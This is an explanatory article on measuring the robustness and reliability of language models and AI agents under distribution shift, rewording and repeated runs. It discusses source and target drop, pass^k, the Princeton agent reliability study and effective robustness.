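Reading comprehension was still far from solved in 2023. No model kept an F1 score above 90% on a dataset from another source. OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, fell from 91.3% on SQuAD to 66.5% on NewsQA, a set of questions about CNN articles. The smaller OPT-6.7B fell from 91.8% on SQuAD to 65.6% on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google.

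Gupta and colleagues report the model with the smallest gap for each pair, so the sentiment results are a best case. The model with the smallest gap is sometimes a poor one. For BoolQ, the other dataset was a set of yes/no questions called MultiRC, and OPT-350M had the smallest gap, falling from 68.6% to 63.9%. It had little accuracy to lose, because it was not much better on BoolQ than a system that always answers yes. Among models that scored at least 85% on BoolQ, the best result on MultiRC was 71.8%, with a gap of 14 points, three times as large as OPT-350M's. A rating that rewarded small gaps would place that model below OPT-350M, even though it is clearly the better choice for answering MultiRC questions.

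### Source drop and target drop

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, proposed a way to tell a brittle system from a hard dataset. They call the usual gap the *source drop*, which is the model's score on data from the source it trained on minus its score on the new data. The *target drop* compares two models of the same kind on the new data. It is the score of a model trained on data from the new source minus the score of the original model.

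Suppose, using the paper's numbers, that a model trained on book reviews scores 90 on book reviews and 75 on kitchen reviews. Its source drop is 90 − 75 = 15. The same kind of model trained on kitchen reviews scores only 70 on kitchen reviews, so the target drop is 70 − 75 = −5. Because the model trained on book reviews does better on kitchen reviews than the model trained on kitchen reviews, the source drop is not evidence of brittleness, and kitchen reviews are simply harder to classify.

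The two measures always differ by the difference between the two home scores, here 90 − 70 = 20:

source drop = target drop + (home score on the old data − home score on the new data)

The same calculation works on the results of Hendrycks and colleagues and of Gupta and colleagues, since each group trained the same set of models on each dataset in turn.

| Shift | Model | Home score | Score on new data | Score after training on new data | Source drop | Target drop |
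|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN to Daily Mail | BERT Base | 53.2 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Daily Mail to CNN | BERT Base | 48.2 | 51.8 | 53.2 | −3.6 | 1.4 |
| IMDB to SST-2 | LSTM | 89.9 | 63.7 | 87.5 | 26.2 | 23.8 |
| SQuAD to Natural Questions | OPT-6.7B | 91.8 | 65.6 | 80.4 | 26.2 | 14.8 |

The newspaper results are no longer puzzling. BERT Base loses about a point and a half moving in either direction, and the rest of the difference is because the Daily Mail questions are harder. The last two rows have the same source drop for different reasons. SST-2 is hardly any harder than IMDB for an LSTM trained on SST-2, so nearly all of the LSTM's loss is a failure to transfer. For OPT-6.7B, about 11 of the 26 points are due to Natural Questions being harder, which leaves a loss of 15.

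Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 shifts with 18 models on seven tasks. They changed only the topic and gave every topic within a task the same amount of training data. When they divided SQuAD into six subjects, such as history and technology, a large RoBERTa model lost 0.3 points on average. It lost 3 points on reviews of different products and airlines. The biggest losses came on the task of identifying the opinion about one feature, such as a laptop's battery, where the average score fell from 73 to 49.

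In these experiments, a large source drop often just meant that the new data were harder. Among tuned models, the difference between home scores explained about 75% of the variation in source drops for reading comprehension but only 34% for sentiment. The source drop is therefore a somewhat better sign of brittleness for sentiment.

The source drop can also hide a problem when a model is tested on easier data. Its score may hold steady or rise even though a model trained on that data would do much better. On sentiment, the large RoBERTa model's worst source drop was 14 points, but its worst target drop was 20.

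A practical drawback of target drop is that it requires labelled training data from the new source. A company that had such data would often simply train on it. Source drop needs less data but depends heavily on a home score that may be wrong. For example, Gupta and colleagues list a T5 model trained on NewsQA that scored 22% on NewsQA and 88% on SQuAD. OPT-13B reached 66.5% on NewsQA without training on it, so the 22% is probably an evaluation error and the apparent 66-point gain is meaningless.

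### New test sets made by the old method

A home score can also be too high because of the test questions themselves. Developers may have compared so many systems on the same questions that they chose systems that suit those questions in particular (a form of overfitting). The questions and answers may also have leaked into the training data (contamination). In both cases, accuracy will fall on new questions even if the source hasn't changed. Researchers can test for this by collecting new questions, following the original method as closely as possible.

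In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new version of ImageNet, the standard test for image classifiers. They took new photographs from Flickr, the same website used for the original, and had online workers check them in the same way. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new test, ImageNetV2, than on the original.

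Recht and colleagues found that each point of accuracy gained on the old images went with a gain of more than a point on the new ones. If models had overfitted to the old test set after years of competition on it, those gains should have shrunk on the new images. The researchers concluded that accuracy was lower on the new images because they were slightly harder.

The difficulty depended on selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that a photograph showed a given object. Recht and colleagues had matched the new images to the old ones on this measure. When they instead used only the images with the highest agreement, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test.

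Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a fault in the matching. Only a few workers had checked each photograph, so its measured frequency depended partly on chance. The new candidates from Flickr were worse on average than the photographs already in ImageNet, so a candidate with, say, 70% agreement was more likely to have scored above its true frequency than an ImageNet photograph with the same figure. This made the new dataset harder than the original, despite the careful matching. After correcting for this, the researchers could account for all but 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop.

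Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) made four new test sets for SQuAD in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. One had new questions on Wikipedia articles, like the original, and the results showed no evidence of overfitting. The others used different kinds of text, and the average F1 score fell by 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews.

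The Wikipedia set makes the other three much easier to interpret. The models did well on new questions from the old source, so their losses on Reddit and Amazon must have something to do with the change of text. People's scores fell little or not at all, so the questions weren't generally harder. Because the team checked the main alternative explanations, this is some of the clearest evidence that a real change of source hurt reading systems of that time.

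Leaked test questions became a prominent concern with large language models. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of more than 1,000 new problems in the style of GSM8K. They matched its difficulty to the original and kept it off the web. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models of 2024 showed little or no loss. With tests of this size, a difference of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

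To find out whether leaks were responsible, they measured how likely each model was to generate the text of GSM8K's problems. Models that were more likely to do so tended to have larger gaps, though the correlation was moderate (*r*² = 0.36). Memorisation was probably part of the cause. Even the models with large gaps solved many problems they couldn't have seen, so they had also learned some arithmetic.

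### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the web

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines test data as out-of-distribution when the joint probability distribution of inputs and answers differs from the one in training. The difference may be in the texts, in how often each answer is correct, or in the correct answer for a given text. Anyone can check for these differences with a classifier trained only on IMDB, but not with a large language model whose training data are secret.

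Researchers have often used the old datasets anyway. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that its test sets are out-of-distribution for the models it covers. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, presents BOSS as a way to measure how such models handle data unlike their training data. But Yuan and colleagues, who built BOSS, wrote in 2023 that it was unclear which of their datasets were out-of-distribution for large language models, and that leaked test data could inflate the scores.

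Even without a leak, the old pairs may no longer involve any shift. A model trained on much of the public web has seen film reviews, restaurant reviews and complaints about kitchen appliances, in many lengths and styles. Its score on SST-2 may reflect real skill at judging sentiment, but it hardly tests the model on unfamiliar material.

Some researchers therefore define the shift by the solved examples in the prompt. For example, the model gets a few labeled Amazon reviews and then classifies tweets. Calderon and colleagues found that this mismatch mattered little for GPT-4, which averaged 95.2% on sentiment with examples from the topic being tested and 94.7% with examples from another.

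Yuan and colleagues ran similar tests with GPT-3.5. When given examples from Amazon, it scored 87.8% on Amazon reviews and 65.3% on tweets, a source drop of 22.5 points. When they replaced the examples with labelled tweets, it scored 66.8% on tweets, so the target drop was 1.5 points. The target drop was 2 points or less on the other two sentiment datasets. The tweets were hard for GPT-3.5 whichever examples were used. But a few examples have a much weaker effect than training, so we can't infer from these results how well a model tuned on tweets would have done.

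Yuan and colleagues consider a shift in time the only kind that anyone can be sure of. Testing for it means using material that appeared after a model's developers had finished collecting training data. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *MathArena*, testing models on problems from mathematics competitions soon after the organisers released them. They found strong signs that an older competition, the 2024 AIME for American school students, had leaked into training data.

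A model can't have trained on competition problems written after its training data was collected, but those problems may closely resemble ones from the last thirty years. A model could therefore do very well on them and still fail on a hospital's internal notes, which were never on the web. New problems may also be harder or easier than last year's, so evaluators need a reference for difficulty, such as the scores of human contestants.

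## Experiments that repeat and reword the same task

A language model can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on another, even if neither the question nor the model has changed, because it normally picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates.

Running the same tasks several times shows whether a system fails on the same ones each time, which a single run can't show. Suppose two customer-service systems each handle 90% of an airline's requests correctly. The first always fails on the same tenth, say group bookings, while the second fails on a different tenth each time. The airline can send group bookings to its staff and trust the first system with everything else, but it can't do this with the second because it can't predict which requests will fail.

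### pass@k and pass^k

Researchers summarise repeated tries in two ways. pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k tries, and pass^k is the chance of success in all k. If a system solves a task with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k

pass^k = *p*^k

The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks. The table compares three invented systems that are all 90% accurate.

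| System | Accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task 90% of the time | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| Always solves 80% of tasks, solves the rest half the time | 90% | 98.8% | 81.3% |
| Always solves 90% of tasks, never solves the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The first and last rows are the extremes. A system with 90% accuracy can have a pass^4 anywhere between about 66% and 90%, depending on how concentrated its failures are on particular tasks.

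The right measure depends on the use. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test every attempt automatically and keep one that works. An airline should look at pass^k, because four customers with the same request ought to get the same correct answer.

Similar arithmetic applies to tasks with many steps. Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on single questions could still fail most multi-step tasks. If a model is 97% accurate on each step and its errors are independent, its chance of getting every step right drops below half at 23 steps.

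Errors often aren't independent. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn against multiplying reliabilities, because agents built on the same model tend to fail together. Assuming independence then underestimates the reliability of a chain of steps that must all succeed, and overestimates the reliability of a set of backups where only one must. If three systems each fail on 10% of tasks, all three will fail on 0.1% of tasks if their errors are independent, but on 10% if they always fail on the same ones.

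### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind built a benchmark around this problem in November 2026. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts are grouped into 136 families, each with a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic the same.

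The family score, family pass^4, combines repetition with rewording. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, a model gets credit for a family of four prompts only if all 16 answers, four per prompt, are correct. The team collected six answers per prompt, which gives 15 possible sets of four. If one of the six answers is wrong, only five of those sets are all correct, so the usual estimate of the prompt's pass^4 is one third.

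Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and a family pass^4 of 92.4%. Faisal also lists family pass^4 scores of 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6% for the weakest model.

Astra's mistakes must have been concentrated in roughly ten of the 136 families. It completed 92.4% of the families, but would have completed only about 70% if each of the 16 answers in a family had independently had a 97.8% chance of being right. Across all models, Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, although only 58% of the prompts include an image. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with errors on text.

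The team also measured family pass@4, which gives credit for solving a family at least once. The top five models all scored 100%, and the weakest scored above 98%. The difference between the two family scores, which the team calls the Family Reliability Gap, ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. For some questions, a high family pass@4 doesn't show that a model has the ability but uses it inconsistently, because the model could have guessed. A model that can't count the mugs but guesses three, four or five at random will hit the right answer, four, at least once in four tries about 80% of the time.

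A more serious objection is that the team used a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This leaves out the easy questions that all five models got right every time, so the exam can't be used to estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general.

The filter was not very strict, however, because five models with four tries each gave every question 20 chances to produce an error. Even if every model has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly, the question has about a 64% chance of qualifying. At 99%, the chance is still about 18%. Many of the selected questions may therefore have been ones that models got right nearly every time. The results of a single try and a long run of tries differ most on such questions, so the selection probably widens the gap between the two scores.

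The five models used for filtering date from the first half of 2026, and the leading models in the results are newer, so the team didn't pick questions based on the newer models' chance errors. But newer models may share weaknesses with earlier ones from the same company. Two of the five filtering models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, which may have slightly favoured OpenAI's models in the ranking.

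People also did less well than the benchmark's name suggests. At least three out of four human raters answered each seed correctly, but Faisal reports that their average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%, compared with 96% to 98% for the leading models. To show that people are more reliable, researchers would have to give them the same test, which requires 16 correct answers per family.

With only 136 families, a score of 85% has a standard error of about 3 points, so small differences between models mean little. Rojas reports that DeepMind is keeping 432 of the 544 prompts private, so leaked answers are less likely to affect the results than they are with older benchmarks.

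### Repeated runs of AI agents

An exam of single questions doesn't test AI agents, for which consistency probably matters most. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. If it makes a mistake, it may issue the wrong refund or delete a file.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The team, based at Princeton University, chose models released between March 2024 and May 2026, from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and ran them on two benchmarks:

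- GAIA consists of questions that require an agent to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. The Princeton team used 165 of them. The grader compares the agent's final answer with a known one and allows for some differences in format.
- τ-bench simulates customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a company's rules and changes bookings in a database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. The Princeton team used 26 of its airline tasks.

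Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero wherever the model allowed it. Some variation remained, because rounding errors in the arithmetic depend on things like how busy the server is.

*Outcome consistency* measures whether an agent succeeds or fails at the same tasks each time. If *p* is the share of runs in which it solves a given task, then:

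outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent solves it in all five runs, 0.36 if it solves it in four runs, and only 0.04 if it solves it in three. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would still average 0.2, because its five results would sometimes agree by chance.

By this measure, consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved in another run, so pass@k was well above pass^k. They also tended to choose similar types of action in a different order each time, and on GAIA their computing use varied widely from run to run. Such variation can be harmless if the agent always gets the right result, but it makes the agent's costs hard to budget for and its work harder to audit.

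### Full marks for always failing

An agent that fails every task in every run has *p* = 0 throughout, so its outcome consistency score is a perfect 1. This is deliberate, since the team wanted to measure consistency separately from accuracy, but it makes the scores easy to misread.

A small agent that always solves 10% of tasks and never solves the others would have an outcome consistency of 1. A larger agent that always solves 60% of tasks and has an 80% chance of solving each of the rest would have an accuracy of 92%, but an outcome consistency of only 0.74. Almost anyone would choose the larger agent, which scores far higher on pass^4, at 76% against 10%.

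This matters for one of the study's more surprising findings, that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. That may be true, but some of the smaller models' consistency could come from repeatedly failing the same tasks. The team suggests this explanation for a similar pattern on GAIA, where some models were more consistent on harder questions. To test the first explanation, one could compare large and small models on tasks that both solve at least some of the time.

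The same caution applies to the study's main result. Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but the overall reliability score improved only a little. That score averages consistency, robustness and how well agents predict their own failures. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

Part of this follows from how the team measured reliability. If a new model always solves a task that an old model always failed, accuracy goes up but outcome consistency stays the same, even though the customer now gets the right answer every time. So the study is good evidence that agents still vary from run to run, but weaker evidence that they have become only slightly more dependable. The growth of pass^k over the same period would be more informative about how much more dependable they have become.

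### Broken tools and reworded instructions

The Princeton team also ran the tasks under altered conditions and measured robustness as a ratio:

robustness = accuracy under the changed conditions ÷ original accuracy, up to a maximum of 1

If an agent drops from 80% to 72%, its robustness is 0.9. An agent that drops from 20% to 18% also scores 0.9, although it has lost only 2 points instead of 8. The ratio also compares only totals, so gains on some tasks can hide losses on others.

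In one set of runs, the team simulated faults such as timeouts, server errors and garbled responses. Most models scored close to 1 on τ-bench and nearly as high on GAIA. Their scores were about the same when the data format changed, for example when a database returned "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00" or renamed "flight_number" as "flightNumber".

Most of the faults never reached the agent. The software triggered one on 20% of calls, then made up to three attempts to recover before passing an error to the agent. These attempts had success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only 10.5% of the faults persisted, affecting about 2% of all calls. An agent that made ten calls per task would receive no errors in about four tasks out of five. The near-perfect scores therefore show that agents can cope with rare faults, but are little evidence of how they would handle a service that is down for an hour.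 The format changes also cover only some of what agents encounter in practice, as the team acknowledges.

Rewording the instructions caused more trouble. The team had GPT-4o write five casual versions of each task, with typos, abbreviations and incomplete sentences. For example, a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands became, in one version, "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". On τ-bench, such changes made little difference to most of the leading models, but on GAIA several models did much worse. The newest models were generally a little more robust than older ones.

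Some of these rewordings may have changed the difficulty of the task. Another version of the Eiffel Tower question mentions France and asks directly for the population of Paris, so the agent can skip two steps. The automatic filter removed formatting errors and very short texts but couldn't detect changes in difficulty. If about 7% of the rewordings were bad, as with FLUKE's rewrites into casual English, the bad ones could explain a small drop in accuracy but not a large one.

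### Is the model sensitive or the grader strict?

There is also a dispute over how much of this sensitivity comes from the models and how much from the grading. An agent might answer the original question with "2,100,000" and the casual version with "about 2.1 million". A person would accept both, but a program that looks for an exact match may reject the second. The evaluator will then record a failure of robustness even though the agent understood the question. Casual wording makes this more likely because people tend to answer casual questions casually, and language models have learned from people's writing.

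The Princeton results fit this explanation. Rewording hurt performance most on GAIA, which uses a form of exact matching. τ-bench checks the state of a database, so the phrasing of the agent's replies doesn't affect its score, and most leading models lost little there.

Rabanser and colleagues explain the difference another way. In τ-bench, an agent has only a few sensible actions, so one that slightly misreads the task will usually still make the right booking. In GAIA, a slight misreading can start the agent on a different web search, and the error grows with each step. This explanation is also plausible, but the two benchmarks differ in both grading and structure, so comparing them can't settle which explanation is right.

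A better test would be to keep the agents' GAIA answers and have people grade them again, accepting any answer that means the same as the correct one. This would show whether the drop came from the grading or from wrong answers by the agents. A language model could regrade the answers more cheaply, but it might accept some that are subtly wrong, which would make the agents look more robust than they are.

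Grading can't be the whole explanation. In Humanity's First Exam, most of the wrong answers came from misjudging a picture, which no change of format would fix. Strict grading is also sometimes appropriate. If another program will read the agent's answer, "about 2.1 million" may well cause an error, and the user will care that the agent's format depends on how someone phrased the request.

### Confidence and harm

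Inconsistent agents would be less of a problem if they could tell when they were likely to be wrong. After each task, the Princeton team asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, then checked the ratings for *calibration* and *discrimination*. Calibration is whether the ratings match the success rate overall, so that tasks rated at 80 succeed about 80% of the time. Discrimination is whether the agent gives higher ratings to the tasks it solved than to those it failed. An agent that solves 70% of its tasks and rates every one at 70 is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help users decide which answers to check.

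Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination has improved somewhat on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, most models' confidence ratings were no better than chance at identifying the tasks they had failed. With most of these models, a company would gain very little by letting an agent work alone whenever its confidence rating is high.

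Pass^k handles uncertainty rather crudely. Pan and colleagues argue that a system behaves reliably when it notices a gap in its reasoning and hands the task to a person, but pass^k usually counts declining to answer as a failure, the same as a confident error. They would count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure, whereas pass^k counts it as a success.

The severity of errors matters too. The Princeton team used GPT-4o to look for broken rules in the agents' work, such as skipping an identity check. Recent models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind. Because a language model identified the violations, these counts are less certain than results from checking the database.

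### Faulty tasks and narrow tests

τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but an earlier review had found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong reference answers or ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 for their main results, then compared these with results on the full set.

Removing the faulty tasks raised every agent's accuracy. It also improved nearly all the scores for safety and for predicting failure, particularly calibration. This makes sense, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. The way consistency is scored may be part of the reason. If a wrong answer key makes a task impossible to pass, every agent fails it every time, so the task counts as perfectly consistent. Removing it can lower the consistency score even though it improves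 the benchmark.

The cleaned set has only 26 tasks, so for an agent with 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 9 points when we generalise to other tasks of the same kind. Running each task five times reduces the effect of luck within a task but doesn't make up for having so few tasks.

Two benchmarks also cover only a fraction of what people use agents for, and their results often differ. The Princeton team's summary page, *Key Findings*, warns that an agent can be reliable on open-ended research but struggle with customer service, or the reverse. For each benchmark, the team also used only one scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools and manages its steps. A different scaffold, such as one that checks the agent's work before submitting it, might produce quite different results with the same model.

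The temperature setting also limits the comparison. At temperature zero, agents vary less than they would at the settings many developers use, so the study may overstate how consistent they are in practice. Reasoning models don't let users change the temperature, so they ran on their default settings and may have varied more than the others for reasons unrelated to their size or skill.

Pan and colleagues, who come from reliability engineering, say that after any change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow, the affected parts need retesting. A company that switches to a newer model for its higher accuracy can't assume the old model's consistency scores still apply.

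## Comparisons across many models: does accuracy predict robustness?

Developers could skip the extra work of testing robustness and rank models by accuracy alone if more accurate models were always more robust, and by a predictable amount. To check whether this holds, researchers test many models for both and plot one score against the other, with one point per model. If the points lie close to a line, accuracy predicts robustness well. If models with the same accuracy vary widely in robustness, anyone who needs a robust model has to measure robustness as well.

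### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared more than 3,000 image models. They trained the models on one dataset, then measured accuracy on held-out images from that dataset and on images from another source. The models ranged from simple methods, such as giving an image the label of the training images it most resembles, to the leading neural networks of the time.

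On most of the shifts they tested, the points fell close to a straight line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for, so an R² of 1 means every point lies exactly on the line.

| Trained on | Tested on | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, new photographs collected by the old method | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, small pictures of animals and vehicles | CINIC-10, the same categories from another collection | 949 | 0.991 |
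| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images from 2016 to 2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, after pre-training on ImageNet | Photographs from cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs only | Photographs from cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

Models usually did worse on the new images, but how much worse was predictable from their accuracy on the original images. Longer training, more data from the same source and different training settings all moved models along the same line relating the two accuracies.

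The line is straightest on a stretched scale (the *probit* scale), where going from 98% to 99% accuracy counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. This makes sense because the first step halves the errors, while the second barely reduces them. An ordinary percentage scale also tends to bend the line because it has a ceiling at 100%.

The pattern did not hold for some shifts. In Camelyon17, models detect breast cancer in tissue images and are tested on images from a hospital that was not in their training data. Models that scored 95% on images from the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on images from the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove this variation.

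Even the type of noise can affect how well accuracy predicts robustness. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 images separately, R² was only 0.44. When they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images, so that neighbouring pixels tended to change together, R² was 0.93. A developer would have had trouble predicting this difference without running the test.

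### Effective robustness

If accuracy on new data mostly follows from ordinary accuracy, a high score on new data may just mean that the model is good at the task. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed measuring how far a model lies above the line. They call this *effective robustness*:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

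Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model *f* on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted data, and β gives the accuracy on shifted data that the line predicts from acc₁. The researchers fitted the line to 78 ordinary models, whose developers had not specifically tried to make them robust.

Their paper compares two models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted data, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Suppose that ordinary models with 80% on the standard test usually get 68% on the shifted data, and those with 90% usually get 80%. Model A's effective robustness is then 75 − 68 = 7 points, well above the line, and model B's is 76 − 80 = −4 points. But model B is still slightly more accurate on the shifted data, so it is the better choice for someone who only wants correct answers.

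Effective robustness is most useful for judging training methods. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that most techniques meant to improve robustness did little to help models handle natural shifts, such as photographs from another collection. Training on more varied data was the main exception, but the gains were small. Among the more accurate models, the best results on new image collections were 1 to 2 points above the line, and one model trained on 300 million images was slightly below it.

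A method can also raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on shifted data. Image models trained to withstand deliberate tampering were on average 6.7 points above the line on a test that uses the worst of several similar video frames. But the training reduced their ordinary accuracy so much that those built on ResNet-50, a common design, scored on average 8.5 points lower on the difficult frames than the same design without it. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, which is the accuracy on shifted data with the special training minus the accuracy without it. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

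Effective robustness is harder to apply to large language models because the line comes from models that share a home dataset, and a model trained on much of the web doesn't have one. Miller and colleagues saw a small version of this problem when they ran models trained only on ImageNet against CIFAR-10 without further training. These models followed a different line from models trained on CIFAR-10. How robust a model looks therefore depends on which models it is compared with.

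### Film reviews and reading comprehension

Most of this evidence is about images. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023) measured effective robustness on text datasets, including IMDB, SST-2 and SQuAD, to find out whether models that need fewer training examples to reach a given accuracy are also more robust. This seems plausible, because a classifier trained on only a few hundred IMDB reviews has had less chance to learn the quirks of IMDB.

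They trained each model on subsets of different sizes, which let them compare models at the same home accuracy. They then tried three ways of making models learn from fewer examples. All three worked, but their effect on robustness depended on the task. The table shows the average effect over several new datasets. "Inference" means judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Change | Sentiment | Reading comprehension | Inference |
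|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | More robust | Little change | Little change |
| More pre-training text | More robust | Little change | More robust |
| Phrasing the task as a prompt during tuning | More robust, but only with little training data | Not tested | More robust, but only with little training data |

There were also exceptions to the averages. Among models trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDB reviews, the larger ones were less robust. They were more accurate on SST-2 but no better on IMDB, so they fell further below the IMDB accuracy that their SST-2 scores predicted. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the length of the reviews, since a larger model is no better at extending what it has learned from single sentences to whole paragraphs. In reading comprehension, more pre-training text didn't help on average, but it did help models trained on SQuAD to answer biomedical questions.

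A developer can't assume that a general improvement will carry over to a particular shift. Even among sentiment datasets, which are fairly similar, making the model bigger helped on some shifts and hurt on another.

### The case that accuracy is enough

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that models become robust on a task once they master it. They conclude that researchers may be able to put less effort into measuring robustness, and that models are already reliable enough to use on older tasks such as IMDB.

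By robustness they mean consistency across versions of a question with the same meaning. They took 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from IMDB and BoolQ to the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, and gave them to nine models with downloadable weights. Each model answered every question in 24 configurations, made by combining:

- two wordings of the instructions
- two or four solved examples
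- no noise, spaces replaced by another character such as a tab, or 70 random characters before and after the prompt
- a temperature of 0.2 or 0.6.

A model got credit for consistency on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. On IMDB, where every model's accuracy was between 95% and 97%, consistency ranged from 81% to 94%. On harder datasets, both scores were lower. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also point to ToRR, a separate benchmark of questions about tables, where the correlation across datasets was 0.91.

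This is a much stronger result than HELM's correlation between accuracy and robustness, which was partly a product of HELM's worst-case scoring. Here, a model's consistency score doesn't depend on whether its answers are right. Consistency and accuracy are still connected, though, and some arithmetic shows how much of the result to expect from that connection alone.

### How much consistency does accuracy guarantee?

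Suppose a model averages 97% accuracy over the 24 configurations. It then makes an average of 24 × 0.03 = 0.72 mistakes per question. If these are spread as widely as possible, with no more than one mistake on any question, the model makes a mistake on 72% of the questions and gets the other 28% right every time. Its consistency must therefore be at least 28%. It could be as high as 100% if the model always gets the same 3% of questions wrong.

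If mistakes fell at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get a question right all 24 times with a probability of 0.97^24, or about 48%. Across all the models, consistency exceeded baselines calculated this way by an average of 43 points on IMDB and 63 points on BoolQ, so high accuracy alone doesn't explain the high consistency.

But the baseline is easy to beat, because it assumes that every question is equally hard. Some reviews are clearly enthusiastic and others are ambiguous, so mistakes will cluster on the ambiguous ones whether or not the model is robust. A model might always label 90 of 100 reviews correctly and have a 70% chance of getting each of the other ten right. Its accuracy would be 97% and its consistency about 90%, far above the baseline, yet its label for one review in ten would depend on chance or on irrelevant details of the prompt. In the real IMDB results, 6% to 19%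 of reviews got more than one label, which is a lot for a task the models seemed to have mastered.

Most of the correlation also comes from differences between datasets. Average accuracy ranges from 45% on GPQA to 97% on IMDB, and these differences account for about 87% of the variance in accuracy in the published results. The study is therefore good evidence that models answer easy questions more consistently than hard ones, but much weaker evidence that the more accurate of two models will be more consistent.

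On BoolQ, for example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were about one point apart in accuracy, but their consistency was 78% and 56%. With 100 questions each, the 22-point gap is more than three standard errors, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report this case and accept that models can differ in this way, but consider such differences modest next to the overall trend. For someone choosing between these two models, the difference matters more than the trend.

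Models with low accuracy can also score high on robustness, because ToRR's robustness score, like the Princeton team's outcome consistency, is perfect for a model that always fails. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial tables, the small Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 4% and the highest robustness of all 14 models, at 63%. Across these models, the correlation between accuracy and robustness is about −0.1 on FinQA, or 0.6 without Llama 3.1 8B. On the easier WikiTableQuestions, it is 0.98. Some agents in the Princeton study were also more consistent on harder questions.

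Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report similar results when counting only the questions that a model gets right every time. But this measure has the same problem as HELM's, because the share of such questions can't exceed the model's accuracy.

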